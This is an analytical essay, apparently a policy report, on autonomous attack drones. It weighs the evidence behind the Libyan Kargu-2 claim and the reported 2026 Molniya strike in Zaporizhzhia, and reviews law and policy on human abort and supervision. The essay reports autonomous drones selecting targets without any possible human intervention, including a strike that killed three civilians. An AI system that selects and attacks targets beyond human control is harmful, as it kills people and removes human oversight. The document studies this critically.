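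The experts also did not report that a Kargu had killed anyone. They did write of "significant casualties", but in the UN text those words refer to the Pantsir S-1, an air-defence system that Haftar's side was losing to drone attacks. James Vincent's otherwise careful article in The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints, applies them to Haftar's forces in general. People may well have died in the Pantsir vehicles, but the experts gave no number and did not say which weapons caused which losses. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, pointed out that the fighting also involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it even harder to attribute a death to one type of drone.

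The sourcing is thin as well. Trimble (2021) reports in *UN*, an Aviation Week article, that a footnote attributes the claim about the Kargu to a single confidential source. Readers can't tell whether this source was someone who had set up the drones and would know which mode they were in, or a soldier who had fled from them and would not. The passage attracted little attention until late May 2021, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an article about it and headlines about killer robots followed.

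### The denials, and a drone that looks the same either way

STM's chief executive rejected the story, saying that an operator has to press a button before a Kargu attacks and can cancel the attack until the strike. Turkey's defence procurement chief also denied it. Both men were in a position to know how the drone works, but one was selling it and the other represented the government that had brought advanced weapons into the Libyan war.

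Even if the chief executive's statement is accurate, it doesn't specify what pressing the button does. It could mark one truck in a live video, or start a search in which the software picks the truck. Cancelling "until the strike" requires a working link to the drone. Most importantly, he was describing how the product is meant to work, whereas the UN experts were describing how somebody had programmed it in one war.

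STM's advertising also casts some doubt on his account. The Verge quotes the company's claim that onboard machine learning lets the drone respond to stationary or moving targets, "i.e. vehicle, person etc.", and Trimble found a description of an autonomous mode on STM's website. Neither is evidence that a crew in Libya used such a mode. McDonald thinks the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher who studies drone warfare, thinks the UN report "heavily implies" that it was.

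Kallenborn also told The Verge that autonomy is mostly a matter of programming, so a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". It has the same rotors, camera and radio in either mode, and it dives in the same way. A bystander's video of the attack therefore can't show whether a person or the software chose the target, and the wreckage would contain a receiver in both cases.

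Electronic records could provide better evidence. The ground station's log might list every command and its time, and the drone's memory might show whether a person or the software set the aimpoint. A recording of radio traffic could show whether the drone was still sending video during the dive. Neither the UN passage nor the denials include such records. The claim that a Kargu attacked people by itself in Libya is therefore plausible but unproven, and so is the claim that an operator could have called it off.

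### The attack on Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap Russian one-way attack drone, a small plywood aeroplane with a declared range of up to 40 kilometres. On 6 July 2026 one exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a university student, and two men whom The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

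In August the New York Times reported that software had guided the drone without a pilot. According to Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Russian operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and, once close, to choose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks.

*Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, a Tom's Hardware summary of the Times investigation, reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach to the tanks, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

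The three people therefore seem to have died because the drone couldn't get past a building, not because its software misidentified them as a target. The software may not yet have selected a particular tank when the drone hit the wall. Kramer's "most likely" is an inference from what developers had trained the software to find, and the published accounts mention no log of what this drone's camera had detected.

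A pilot with live video might have steered over the roof, but with the same orders would then have flown into the petrol station, perhaps killing more people. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia has been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. If so, people had already decided to attack a place where civilians buy fuel, and an abort control would have helped only if one of them had changed their mind.

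Without a link, the last abort point was the launch, since nobody could stop the attack after that. At an assumed 100 km/h, a Molniya takes 24 minutes to fly 40 kilometres, and a queue can form at the pumps in that time. The commit point came later, when the software accepted a target, though on this flight it may never have accepted one.

### What the investigators found

A Ukrainian forensic team examined wreckage from the fatal strike and from other Molniyas that had come down in the city. Ukrainian drone experts and military officials also contributed to the findings. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news outlet Meduza, lists the evidence that convinced them, which varies considerably in value.

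The drone was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals, so an operator could not have been watching live video over an ordinary radio link. Radio silence alone doesn't rule out an abort, because a drone can receive an order without transmitting. Radio monitoring also can't distinguish a silent autonomous drone from one that a person is steering through a cable. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia is already testing a Molniya that trails a glass fibre back to its operator.

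The investigators found no antenna for communicating with an operator, which is more informative. An explosion can tear an antenna off, so the drones that failed to explode are especially useful evidence. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the debris of two of them. According to Euromaidan Press, the Molniya that Ukrainian crews shot down over Zaporizhzhia in early July also had a camera and an onboard computer but no control antenna. A careful examiner would also look for a receiver, since an antenna can be small enough to fit inside the body, and for a spool of fibre.

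The computer was a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Reporters photographed the modules in the two drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. It is good evidence that the drone could run recognition software, but the same computer could also track a target that a person had locked onto in the image, or compare the ground with stored pictures. The Insider notes that Ukrainian intelligence has also found one in a Russian cruise missile. The module is much stronger evidence of autonomy in a drone that cannot receive signals from an operator, because nobody could have marked the target during the flight.

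The software is the most direct evidence. Ukrainian officials said that the module was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and the code listing the types of target it could recognise, such as propane tanks. The list doesn't prove that the software chose a target on this flight, but there would be little reason to load one into a drone that only flies to coordinates.

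Readers have to rely on the officials' account of what the code contains. Meduza points out that the Times article doesn't show wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the photographs that Nvidia confirmed came from the two other drones. The claim that the fatal drone was built the same way therefore rests on Ukrainian investigators, who work for one side in the war.

Some of the evidence predates the deaths, which makes the account more credible. On 3 July Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. He had earlier described a Molniya that had no control antenna and attacked a Ukrainian facility. Beskrestnov is no more neutral than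 the investigators, but he can't have invented the warning to explain the deaths, because they happened three days later, on 6 July.

An outside laboratory could answer many of the remaining questions by copying the memory of a recovered module, running the software on video of petrol stations to see what it selects, and checking the hardware for any kind of receiver. Future investigators may have less evidence to examine, because according to Beskrestnov, the Molniya that Ukraine shot down also carried a separate circuit meant to destroy it when somebody opened the cover.

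### Six drones, but probably not a swarm

On the available evidence, the six drones were a salvo, meaning they were launched together. They transmitted nothing by radio, so they couldn't exchange data in the usual way, and no published account describes them dividing up targets or replacing one another. Russia launched Molniyas at the city in waves, which requires planning on the ground but no communication in the air.

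Drones could still coordinate without radio, though. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russia's V2U drones appear to coordinate in groups using visual markings. A drone could use its camera to follow a neighbour. To rule this out for the Molniyas, an investigator would have to look for markings on the airframes and for software that recognises them.

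The distinction between a swarm and a salvo affects how the attack might have gone wrong. If the six drones carried the same software and flew to the same petrol station, several could have picked the same propane tank, because no drone could signal its choice to the others. A swarm without receivers would have been no easier to abort than a salvo.

### Comparing the two cases

| | Libya, 2020 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
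|---|---|---|
| Capability | STM advertised software that recognises vehicles and people | Ukrainian officials found code for recognising propane tanks and other targets |
| Mode of use | Unknown, since crews can also fly a Kargu by hand | Autonomous after launch, if the reported hardware is complete |
| Link | The Kargu has one, but its state during the attacks is unknown | No operator antenna and no radio signals |
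| Target | Convoys and retreating troops, with no record of who picked which | A petrol station that people chose, and probably its propane tanks |
| Proof | One confidential source, which the maker and a Turkish official contradict | Wreckage and code that Ukrainian investigators examined, and modules that Nvidia identified from photographs |
| Could anyone have aborted? | Possibly | No, not after launch |

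The Zaporizhzhia evidence is much better than the Libyan evidence on almost every point, and it is strongest on the link between operator and drone. The Kargu's brochure lists an abort function, but an abort works only if somebody sends the order in time and the drone receives it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the link works nine times in ten, the operator notices half of the problems, and half of those are noticed early enough to act on. The abort would then succeed in about 22 percent of the cases that call for one (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the drone has no receiver, the success rate is zero regardless of how alert the crew was or what its orders were.

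Physical evidence can prove that a drone was impossible to stop, but it can hardly ever prove that somebody was able to stop it. A receiver in the wreckage would show only that an abort order might have arrived. To prove that somebody could have stopped the drone, an investigator needs the logs, which armies seldom publish.

It also doesn't settle whether the weapon was "fully autonomous", as many reports call it. A lawyer could argue that the drone was semi-autonomous under the American definition because the crew had selected a specific group of targets, the tanks at one petrol station. Others would answer that the crew had picked only a place and a type of object. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool", while the city's air-defence commander said that machines were "making decisions to strike". Both descriptions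 fit the wreckage, and under either one nobody could have intervened.

Defenders of such weapons might reply that artillery shells can't be recalled either. Some experts told Kramer that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a weapon that can identify what it is about to hit is safer than one that can't. That could be true if the software aborts an attack when it detects people. Published accounts of the Molniya describe software that searches for targets, but they don't mention any that detects people in order to avoid hitting them. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC described autonomous weapons as mostly used against certain military objects, where civilians are not present and under close human supervision, but the attack on Zaporizhzhia fits no part of that description.

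### Trials on both sides

Russia had used drones that seem to choose their own targets before Zaporizhzhia. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U near Pokrovsk in October 2025. CSIS considers it "likely" to be fully autonomous, for reasons similar to those in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian analysts found a computer able to run recognition software, but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. The lack of communication parts is better evidence than a missing antenna, which could have broken off in the crash.

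Beskrestnov said in an interview summarised by Gwara Media (2026) that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. Russia began testing the autonomous Molniya in Zaporizhzhia that month. Petrol stations may have been targeted in both cities because developers wanted fixed objects with a distinctive shape, but Kramer writes that the reason is unclear.

This history casts doubt on some claims of a "first". Bondar said the July attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) shortens this to the first deaths that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. But CSIS had already reported that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Those casualties may have been injuries, or deaths that nobody could firmly attribute to the software,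 and only Bondar's narrower wording allows for that.

Euromaidan Press reports that Russia has offered the Molniya for export under the name Lightning 13. The standard version has an operator and a radio link, while the autonomous version has much the same airframe but neither of these. A foreign buyer could therefore end up with either a drone that a person can call off or one that nobody can.

Ukraine is testing similar weapons. In July, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, told Kramer (2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*) about a drone that chooses targets autonomously with no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine has tried it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but hasn't mass-produced it. Fedorov's statement is good evidence that the tests took place, since he had no obvious reason to invent a practice that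 the Red Cross opposes. But he is an enthusiast for robotic warfare, and he gave no results. Meduza wrote in August that no deaths from the Crimean tests had been reported.

Autonomous drones may have killed people elsewhere. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian retelling of a June New Scientist story, reports that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. Its source is a drone maker who supplied the technology and spoke at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. He said this was a test and that nobody had extended it to wider use. Like the Libyan story, the report depends heavily on one person, although he is named and was describing his own product. As its seller, he also gains from the claim to be first.

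Officially, Ukraine keeps a human in the loop for combat decisions. In a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail (2026), the country's defence AI chief wonders how people will keep up once autonomous systems propose decisions faster than anyone can make them. Both armies give similar assurances about the software that processes battlefield data and offers commanders a choice of targets. Command software leaves no wreckage for the other side to examine, and Marina Miron of King's College London says it is impossible to find out how far the assurances are true (*‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera).

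The assurance is easier to check for the drone that Fedorov described. If it has no radio connection and picks its own target, a person can decide where to send it, what it may look for and whether to launch it. Once such a drone is in the air, a Ukrainian commander cannot call it off, just as the Russians who sent the Molniya to the petrol station could not.

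## What law and policy require

No general rule of international law requires an armed drone to have an abort control. The laws of war put duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, including a duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. So a drone that nobody can recall, like the Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, is not illegal for that reason alone. But its crew can't correct a mistake after launch, so they have to do more beforehand.

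### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to call off or suspend an attack once it is apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if they can expect the attack to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Russia and Ukraine have joined the treaty, but the United States, Israel and Turkey have not. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, contains a similar duty. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Hitoshi Nasu applies the duty to both commanders and operators.

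The drone crew doesn't always have to abort when a civilian arrives. If a cyclist rides past a missile launcher that is about to fire on a town, the crew may lawfully continue, because destroying the launcher could save many lives. If a bus stops beside an empty supply truck, they almost certainly have to abort. They also have to abort if they realise that the "tank" is a tractor, because there is then no military advantage to weigh against the harm.

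The word "apparent" in Article 57's rule on cancelling attacks is harder to apply to autonomous drones, because somebody has to notice the problem and the article doesn't specify who. Its planning rules apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the cancelling rule has no such limit, so it is usually taken to cover anyone with the power to stop the attack. This could include the operator watching the video or an officer at headquarters who has just taken a call from a scout.

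If a drone has no receiver, nobody can abort its attack after launch, and the law doesn't require the crew to do so. But they must still stop any part of the attack they can control. Suppose they plan to launch six drones a minute apart and learn after the second launch that the target is a school. They can't recall the two in the air, but they must hold back the other four.

On its own, the duty to abort would give armies a reason not to monitor their attacks, since a crew without a camera feed learns little that could trigger it. Other parts of Article 57 counter that incentive. Before an attack, planners must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. Throughout an operation, the armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians. An officer who switched off a working video feed to avoid having to abort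 would clearly breach the duty of constant care. It is less clear whether a government breaches it by buying a cheaper drone that never had a feed.

Article 57 doesn't require a state to buy weapons that can be recalled, and armies have always used shells and rockets that can't be, but it does affect which weapon a commander may use. If a unit has two kinds of drone that would do the job equally well, and only one can be recalled, the commander should use that one wherever civilians might appear. A unit that has only the other kind may have to give up the attack. A government that buys only drones that can't be recalled therefore reduces the number of attacks its forces can lawfully make.

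In a 2013 report that Rešlová reprints, Christof Heyns, then a UN human rights investigator, discussed the related argument that there might be an obligation to use robots if they could comply with the law better than the human alternatives. The same reasoning could support an obligation to use drones with a working abort. But what is "feasible" depends partly on military circumstances. A radio link can give away the crew's position, and a receiver is of little use where the enemy jams every frequency it can receive. A commander could then reasonably choose a drone without an abort, provided the attack would be lawful even with no chance of correcting it.

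### Soldiers who surrender or are wounded

Article 41 of the same treaty forbids attacks on people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. The ban protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender or are too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. Nasu treats this ban as customary law too.

The law bans attacks on people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. An artillery crew firing at a trench 20 kilometres away usually can't see that one soldier in it has raised his hands, but a drone that hunts people with a camera comes close and picks them out individually. Even if no human sees the video, the better argument is that the army chose a weapon that examines each person before attacking, so it had to make sure the weapon checked for surrender. A lawyer might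 argue instead that nobody could have recognised the surrender, but then removing the operator would also remove the soldier's protection.

Recognition software has great difficulty identifying people who are surrendering or injured. Nasu concludes that using such a drone while knowing it can't spare them may amount to an order to give no quarter (to leave no survivors), which the law forbids outright. Much then depends on what the commander knew. A commander could hardly plead ignorance if a test had shown the software repeatedly attacking people with raised hands, so a reviewer should ask whether anyone has run such a test.

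### Reviewing a weapon before using it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state party that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A party that buys the Turkish-made Kargu drone therefore can't rely on a Turkish review, and Turkey has no duty under Article 36 to carry one out because it isn't a party to the treaty.

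The phrase "some or all circumstances" lets a reviewer attach conditions. A review might approve a drone for use against armoured vehicles in open country, with an operator confirming each target, but reject the same drone for use in a town to search for and attack people. If a weapon's autonomy depends on its settings, an approval is of little use unless it specifies the permitted modes, the software version and what the weapon does when it loses contact with its operator.

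Article 36 has two large weaknesses. Each state reviews its own weapons, with no outside inspector and no obligation to publish the result. The article also doesn't settle whether retrained recognition software counts as a new weapon. If it does, a unit that retrains its network every week would need a new legal review every week. Otherwise, the drone in use may soon be very different from the one that was approved.

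### Limits before launch or supervision afterwards

Nasu and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagree about whether an operator must be able to intervene once a drone is searching for a target.

Nasu argues that commanders can satisfy the law before launch by restricting where and under what conditions the drone operates, and by taking every feasible precaution to make sure no civilians are there. He also sees no gap in accountability, because commanders remain responsible for the weapons they use. In its 2021 statement, which Rešlová reprints, the ICRC also asked for limits on the area, duration and scale of use. But it wanted "effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation" too, and a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, which include tanks but not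 petrol stations.

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to spend 30 minutes searching a two-kilometre square of farmland for armoured vehicles. Scouts have watched the area all morning and seen no civilians. Twelve minutes after launch, a family on a tractor drives in to fetch belongings from an abandoned house.

On Nasu's view, the launch was lawful if the commander had done everything feasible to keep the area empty, such as watching the roads and choosing the shortest useful search. It would have been unlawful if the commander had known that families came back every afternoon. Nasu also accepts that someone must call off the attack if headquarters hears about the tractor while the link is working. But he doesn't require a link, and without one the family's safety depends on whether the software can tell a tractor from a tank.

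Under the ICRC's rules, somebody would supervise the search and could stop it. That would save the family if the supervisor noticed the tractor in time and the order to stop reached the drone. If a jammer had cut the link a minute earlier, the supervisor could do nothing. The ICRC's statement gives no rule for a lost link, but a drone that keeps searching after losing its link plainly isn't under effective supervision. A strict reading would require the drone to stop searching, and the enemy could then protect its vehicles by jamming.

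This example uses invented figures to compare the two kinds of protection. Suppose groups of civilians enter the square at random, on average once every five hours. The chance that at least one group enters during a search of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/5). The table gives the chance that a group enters and nobody suspends the attack, for three search times. The 22 percent success rate for aborts comes from the earlier illustration, in which problems with the link, the operator's attention or the available time could each cause an abort to fail.

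| Length of search | No abort | Abort succeeds 22% of the time | Abort succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.3% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 30 minutes | 9.5% | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| 9 hours | 83% | 75% | 16% |

Cutting the search from 30 minutes to ten protects the civilians more than adding an unreliable abort, but less than adding a reliable one. In a nine-hour search, even a reliable abort leaves a considerable risk. These risks are of an unprotected entry, not of a death, since the drone would still have to attack the family or something close to them.

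The example favours the ICRC's combination of limits and supervision in farmland, where a commander can't control who comes and goes, but Nasu's approach is more convincing where the commander can control access. They also partly answer different questions. Nasu describes what existing law permits, while the ICRC asks for new rules because it thinks the existing ones leave too much unclear.

Nasu and the ICRC would disagree about targeting people even if both were certain that no civilians were in the area. Nasu would allow the drone to search the square for soldiers instead of vehicles, provided it could spare those who surrendered or were wounded. The ICRC would not, because it objects to letting sensors and software replace a human decision about life and death. Nasu answers that many munitions already kill people with no human deciding at the moment of impact. He asks why a drone that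 selects soldiers and harms few civilians would be less humane than long-range artillery, which kills people en masse.

That is a fair challenge if the drone's software works as he assumes. But an artillery crew fires at a place it has chosen, and the shell usually arrives within a minute or two. The drone in the example may attack anywhere in four square kilometres for half an hour, so its crew knows much less about whom it will hit. Heyns also recorded the argument that robots need not be free of mistakes as long as they compare well with the people who would otherwise decide. Nobody has published the figures needed to make that comparison for a drone that hunts people.

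### What the American directive demands

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the armed forces buy or modify autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It chiefly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that a commander can exercise this judgment when deciding to launch, by determining that the weapon suits the situation and that its use will be lawful.

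The 2023 text comes closest to requiring an abort in its rule that a weapon must end an attack or get further input from an operator if it can't finish within the intended time and area. The rule also covers other limits that the commander and operator intend, and testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will stay within all of these limits.

In the farmland example, this rule would stop the drone from following a tank out of the square or searching for more than 30 minutes. It probably wouldn't protect the family, who arrived inside the square before the time was up. The commander could make the absence of civilians one of the "other" constraints, but a drone without a link could follow that constraint only if its software detected people.

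The Department of Defense has no separate rule for lost links in the directive. It lists jamming and "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Designers must reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, but need not eliminate all risk by preventing every attack. A designer could therefore justify a drone that continues after losing its link, if testing showed that the risk of hitting the wrong target was acceptably low.

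The directive also says operators need clear procedures to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions, and feedback on its status. For weapons that use AI, the department's ethical principles call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The directive doesn't specify that an abort order must reach a munition already in flight, or how late in the attack it must work. The phrase "unintended behavior" also fits poorly when the surroundings change, because a drone diving at a tank is behaving as intended even if a family has just stopped beside it.

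US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review of autonomous weapons. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and the department puts many fire-and-forget munitions in that category because an operator has selected their targets. An attack drone that chooses its own targets therefore needs the review even if an operator can abort every attack, while a missile that nobody can recall may be exempt.

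Some supervised defensive weapons are also exempt, including those that protect bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive requires another review if an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, which partly answers the question about retrained software. But somebody still has to decide what counts as substantial, and a series of small updates could add up to a large change that nobody reviewed.

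CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under the present approach, software at headquarters could pick a truck, an officer could approve it in seconds, and the drone that hits it would count as semi-autonomous. A wider definition would bring the software under review, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone more time to stop the drone.

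### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. No revised directive is publicly known as of early December, so outsiders can still check a weapon only against the 2023 text, even if the department has since changed it. Members of Congress should be able to find out more because, according to the Congressional Research Service, a law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

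The memorandum leaves unclear what a revision might contain. It directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Aborting an attack during the drone's dive would satisfy that definition, but arguably so would correcting the software after the drone has hit the wrong vehicle, which would be too late to help the people inside.

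The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. This rules out a remote off switch controlled by the manufacturer, but not one controlled by the operator.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He credited the 2023 directive with ensuring that weapons stay within geographic limits and allow for termination, and argued that weakening those safeguards would risk attacks on American troops, allied forces and civilians. He also warned that an accident could lead a host country to restrict American use of its bases or airspace, so an enemy might deliberately manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause one. He requested answers to six questions by 26 June, including how the department would prevent such manipulation and which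 staff were working to reduce civilian harm.

Nobody outside the Pentagon had seen the revision Gallego objected to, so his letter is a warning about haste rather than evidence that the new text is weaker. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

A defence official told the same outlet that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is misleading because the directive also sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. The statement is true only if launching a weapon counts as being in the loop.

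Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, worries less than Gallego because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Soldiers have good reason to reject a drone that might turn on them, but the military's interest in reliability doesn't guarantee that a human can abort an attack, because a drone can reliably hit whatever matches its target profile and still fail to respond to any order to stop. Horowitz also told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law.

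### The Senate's requirement for a way to stop

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put such a requirement into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the weapons would have to allow human supervision and include ways to intervene or terminate. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and a record of how they selected targets. The department would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. Those records could give investigators the information they lacked in Libya, if anyone outside the department could read them.

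The committee also strongly supports autonomous weapons, and its draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill requires "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" weapons that behave in unintended or illegal ways, but doesn't specify how late in an attack the means must work or what should happen under jamming.

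The bill would also let the defense secretary exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors, after reviewing it and finding it safer and more reliable for its purpose than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees, and any of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This test is sensible if the comparison is fair. But an unsupervised drone could pass just because it was compared with a poor supervised one, such as a drone that loses its link in half of all attacks.

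Reports differ on how much the committee's text would change. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would write the 2023 directive into law and in effect override the president's order to revise it. The Pentagon could then no longer drop those rules on its own. NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't explain what appropriate human judgment would look like, but Liang reads the requirements for supervision and intervention as an attempt to do so. Liang's reading is more persuasive, because a tester can check whether a weapon responds to a stop order. The tests would need money, but the administration has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee them.

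The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. The House version tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves more of the decisions to the department. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on its own draft and the bill the House passed in July. The committee did not say in its announcement whether the requirement for intervention or termination had survived. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate released separate versions that day and still had differences to settle. The requirement is therefore not yet law, and a reviewer will need to check the signed act rather than the June draft.

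### The Geneva talks

A treaty could bind the United States, Russia and other makers of these weapons to a common rule on human intervention if they joined it. Governments have discussed one for 13 years. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft them. The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. No agreed international text yet settles whether a weapon must have an abort, when the abort must work or what a drone should do without a link.

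The ICRC has pressed for binding rules since at least 2021. It argues that the risks are serious, that states need to clarify how existing law applies, and that armies want to use these weapons over larger areas, for longer and in cities. The United States instead proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Both have long maintained that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The June memorandum suggests that the United States also wants to keep a technological lead over rivals that, it asserts, use such systems with little regard for human oversight.

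Nasu doubts that a ban would work even if states agreed to one. He argues that treaties restrain weapons only when states share a political interest in the restraint and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its military benefits, which is hard to establish while the technology is still developing. This is a better argument against a complete ban than against a rule on human intervention. A state that agreed to such a rule could keep its attack drones but would have to give up some of the attacks they can now complete despite jamming.
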